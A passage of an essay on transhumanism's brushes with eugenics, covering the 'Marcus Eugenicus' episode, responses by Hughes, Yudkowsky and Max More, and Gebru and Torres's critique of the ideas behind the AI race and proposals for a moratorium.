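Transhumanism did attract real eugenicists. In 2000, Hughes revealed that a ring of linked transhumanist websites included a neo-Nazi one. Its owner, who called himself "Marcus Eugenicus", wanted states to use force to breed a superior species. The ring's organizer closed the ring rather than expel him, and its successor banned racist sites. In early 2002, the World Transhumanist Association declared doctrines of racial supremacy incompatible with transhumanism. Yudkowsky thought Eugenicus no more represented a branch of transhumanism than Deepak Chopra represents a branch of quantum mechanics. Max More agreed with Hughes that a racist or fascist transhumanism was possible, but said that nobody with such views could be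 an Extropian.

Yudkowsky also argued from history that the Nazis wanted to breed back to an imaginary Aryan past, whereas transhumanists want to create something new and share it with everyone. Even if he was right about the Nazis, this doesn't answer Gebru and Torres, because Huxley was a eugenicist who looked to the future. The offer to share is a better answer, because eugenicists wanted to decide who would have descendants, while Yudkowsky wanted to let every living person grow. Gebru and Torres could reply that he still measured growth largely by intelligence, and his Principles support them on that.

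Their claim that this family of ideas drives the race to build AI is an inference about motives. Profit and military rivalry might have produced much the same race if the Extropians had never met. Torres now wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan doubts that anyone could enforce it without threatening military force. Yudkowsky openly accepts that threat as part of the treaty he wants, and Torres criticizes him for accepting it. Either halt would take the decision from the engineers to whom Yudkowsky gave it in 2000 and give it to governments. Whether the public would then have the say that Hughes wanted depends on how accountable those governments are to their people.
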